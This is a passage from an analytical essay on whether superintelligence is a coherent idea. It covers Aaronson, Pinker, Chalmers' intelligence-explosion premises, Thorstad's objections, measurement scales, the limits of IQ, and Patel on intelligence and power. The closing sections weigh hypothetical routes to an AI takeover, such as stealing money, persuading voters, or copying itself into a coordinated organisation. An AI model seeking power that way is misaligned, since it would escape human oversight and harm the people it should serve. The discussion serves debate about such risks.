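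Aaronson answered that the same was once true of the computer. A nineteenth-century sceptic could have asked why anyone would expect one device to play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do difficult sums. The sceptic would have been right to warn engineers that each task would be very hard, but wrong to conclude that the device made no sense.

Aaronson has the stronger argument in this exchange. If superintelligence is coherent, the remaining question is whether anyone can build it. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate the conservation of energy, and nobody has found a similar law against machines that outperform people in nearly every domain. Aaronson also gives reasons to doubt that humans are near the limit of what is possible. The width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply restricted the size of the brain, and evolution had no reason to make people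 good at algebraic number theory. These reasons suggest that intelligence above the human level is possible, but they aren't evidence that engineers will reach it.

### Pinker's examples four years later

Some of Pinker's remarks about what AI couldn't do in 2022 are now out of date. He wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write an article or a legal brief, except as a demonstration. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and people now use language models for all three purposes every day. He also thought AI was years if not decades away from surpassing human drivers. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, though not on every road or in all weather.

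Pinker expected successes to come from engineering aimed at one problem at a time. That is still largely true of driving. But Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a single general-purpose model, full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, which is hard to reconcile with a future in which each problem has its own system.

His doubts about silly blunders have held up better. Even the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index fell short of the standard Epoch expects of employees. His main argument never depended on these examples, because someone could accept that AI now writes legal briefs and still deny that a general power lies behind its abilities.

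### What each argument requires

People who warn about superintelligence, or look forward to it, make several claims, and some depend much less than others on what "intelligence" means.

| Claim | What it requires | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| AI will outperform people at certain important tasks | A list of tasks and a way to judge success at each | Any concept of general intelligence |
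| AI will be far ahead of people overall | A large lead in most of the domains that matter | A single scale or exact weights |
| AI will improve itself faster and faster | An ability that helps to increase itself, with gains that don't shrink too quickly | The assumption that this ability is "intelligence" |

A claim about listed tasks doesn't need the word "intelligence". Suppose someone warns that an AI might find flaws in banking software faster than banks can repair them. The warning passes XiXiDu's deletion test because it never mentions intelligence, and engineers can check it by measuring how quickly flaws appear and how quickly banks fix them. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of an AI that does first-rate scientific research thousands of times faster than any human. Its effect on the world would be no smaller if people denied that it was truly intelligent.

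Claims about a large gap need more, because they are about many abilities at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), are among the best-known people to make such a claim. On their web page *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they agree with Kelly that intelligence has no single dimension. They also accept that more computing power may not always produce smarter AI, and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. But humans are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and Yudkowsky and Soares think an equally clear gap could open between AI and humans.

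The comparison with chimpanzees answers Kelly's objection, since it shows that one kind of mind can be far ahead of another even without a scale that measures both. The lead doesn't have to cover every ability, since chimpanzees still do better than humans at a few things.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is less useful as a guide to how large a difference between minds has to be to matter. People who lived 50,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but none of them could have done modern chemistry. Much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from knowledge that people have built up and passed on. An AI trained on human writing starts with a lot of that knowledge, so it would need some other advantage to get far ahead of people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that machines have such advantages because they lack some of the limits of biological brains.

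### Growth that feeds itself

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Scott Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it. The steroids make that person stronger. Strength can lead to more strength, and nobody has to believe in an essence of strength to see why. He thinks people have already done something similar with intelligence. They became clever enough to invent writing, which let them learn from one another, and later to add iodine to food, which prevents a deficiency that lowers IQ. An AI that designed better chips would provide the computing power for a better AI.

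Alexander claims only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen. His box of steroids produces a single increase in strength. An explosion would require a row of boxes, each with a tighter lid than the last and enough steroids to let someone open the next one.

The philosopher David Chalmers described what such a row requires in *The Singularity* (2010). To avoid assuming that intelligence is a single thing, he gave a version of the argument that works for any suitable capacity:

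1. There is some mental capacity, *G*, that amplifies itself. A system with more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems that have *G*.
2. People can create a system with more *G* than they have themselves.
3. *G* is connected to another capacity, *H*, that people care about, so that large enough increases in *G* bring increases in *H*.

If all three are true and nothing gets in the way, *G* will explode and *H* will grow with it. For example, *G* might be skill at AI research and *H* skill at medicine. Someone who thinks intelligence has many separate parts can accept the first two premises but will find the third harder to accept, because an AI could become superb at writing software for other AIs and remain poor at negotiating a treaty.

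In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad mainly doubts that the growth would continue. Good ideas get harder to find because researchers tend to use up the easy ones first. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress can also stall at its slowest step, such as building a chip factory, and every machine needs energy and materials. Thorstad adds that even exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady improvement in performance. In chess, for example, each doubling of computing power has added a roughly constant number of rating points.

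The disagreement is about how large each improvement is compared with the one before. Suppose an AI system with a score of 100 designs a successor with a score of 120, which designs another, and so on. If each gain is half the previous one, the scores go 120, 130, 135, 137.5 and never reach 140. If every gain is 20 points, the scores rise steadily without limit. If each gain is 10% larger than the last, the total gain after fifty generations is more than 23,000 points. The systems improve themselves in all three cases, but only the third looks like an explosion.

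History doesn't clearly support either side. Research has become less productive, which suggests shrinking gains, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers. An AI that could copy itself might increase the number of researchers much faster than universities can. But extra researchers would not help if the delay came from a factory or an experiment.

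Even the distinction between shrinking and growing gains depends on the type of scale. Take the five scores in the first case and replace each score *x* with 100/(140 − *x*):

| Generation | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 2.5 |
| Second | 120 | 5 |
| Third | 130 | 10 |
| Fourth | 135 | 20 |
| Fifth | 137.5 | 40 |

Both scales rank the same systems in the same order, but the scores approach the maximum on the original scale and double with every generation on the new one. If intelligence has only an ordinal scale, both sets of scores are correct, and nobody can say whether intelligence is exploding. People could still say whether growth is accelerating in something with its own units, such as how many calculations a chip performs per second or how many research projects a laboratory finishes in a year.

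Kelly ran into this problem in 2017, when he looked for evidence that AI was improving exponentially and found none. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that AI rises one level at a time, while the effort behind each level grows exponentially. Recent measurements could support either description. The Epoch AI index has been rising in roughly a straight line, while METR's time horizon, which reflects the same progress, has been growing exponentially, doubling about every four months. Neither measure can test Kelly's claim that AI was not getting "twice as smart" at regular intervals, because neither gives ratios of intelligence.

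### Past the end of the human range

People discussing superintelligence sometimes imagine machines with an IQ of several hundred or more. The AI researcher Julian Togelius points out that nobody can score 500 on an IQ test, however many questions they get right. In *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity* (2023), he concludes that we have no reason to treat intelligence as an unlimited quantity like mass or energy.

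An IQ is a rank among people, so it has no meaning beyond the point where a person would outrank everyone else. The highest scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 500 would be nearly 27 standard deviations above the mean. If scores followed a normal curve that far, about one person in 10¹⁵⁶ would reach it, but only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived.

The imaginary "height quotient" does not have this difficulty. A quotient of 500 would be about 3.6 metres. No one is that tall, but centimetres can measure lengths beyond any human height, so the number still describes a height. The comparison between intelligence and height clearly fails here, which also explains why Togelius thinks the parody about supersized machines is clever but relies on treating intelligence like mass.

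He also suggests that intelligence might resemble a computer's speed in instructions per second, which means different things on machines with different instructions. Or it might be like travelling in a direction, since going north rules out going south, and getting better at one thing could similarly make a mind worse at another. It might also resemble funniness. People largely agree that some jokes are funnier than others, and might give the best joke they have heard a 10, but it is hard to imagine a joke that deserves 100.

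Intelligence seems less limited than funniness in at least some domains. Chess programs have ratings far above any human's, and those ratings have a clear meaning because the programs play one another. A program rated 400 points above its opponent should score about 91% against it, even if no human could compete with either program. Physicists extended the temperature scale in a similar way, by using new instruments where the old ones stopped working and checking that the two agreed where their ranges overlapped.

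This only works if someone can tell which answers are better. A computer can check a formal proof or count the points in a game, even when no person could have produced the winning moves. Nobody has an equally quick way to judge a plan for ending a war. If an AI's plan were far better than anything a person could devise, people might have to carry it out and wait years to find out.

Kelly also argues that intelligence must have a limit, because no physical quantity is infinite, not even temperature, and he asks why humans couldn't already be at that limit. But the limit may be a long way off. Some physicists think that temperature can't go beyond about 10³² degrees, but this wouldn't help a potter decide whether a kiln can get any hotter. In chess, the limit is certainly above the human level, though it could be closer in other domains, and people have already reached it in noughts and crosses.

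### Intelligence and power

Many arguments about superintelligence conclude that a machine will control the world. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel warns that this conclusion can follow from the definition of intelligence instead of from evidence. When he once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains, someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. By the same standard, Stalin might have been the most intelligent person who ever lived.

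If intelligence means something narrower, such as skill with abstract concepts, powerful people are not the most intelligent. As Patel puts it, physicists are not running the world. He thinks power depends more on the authority and trust needed to get many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government he leads as legitimate, and he would keep very little of that power if he lost office.

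Patel's first definition is nearly the same as Legg and Hutter's, but their formula avoids part of his problem. It puts every agent in the same environments, so one agent can't score higher just because it started as head of government. Real-world achievements depend on position as well as ability. Someone who predicts that a superintelligent AI would take over therefore has to explain how it would use its ability to gain a powerful position, for example by stealing money, persuading voters or running companies.

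Intelligence could still be one of several things that lead to power. A commenter on Patel's argument asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 could become president, and whether Trump would achieve more of his goals with ten extra IQ points. If intelligence, charisma, ambition and luck all help, the most powerful people will seldom be the most intelligent, just as the best basketball players are seldom the tallest people alive.

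Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain became a great power partly because it had many people like him. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ predicts the success of nations better than individual incomes. That evidence is weaker than the Trevithick example because it compares IQ scores between countries, and people of equal ability may score differently in different countries.

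Patel therefore expects automated companies to beat their human competitors in ordinary business, and thinks this is more likely than a single AI outwitting everyone. The commenter replied that the difference should not reassure anyone, because an AI can copy itself, memories included. A single system could then become a large organisation whose members understand one another far better than human colleagues do.
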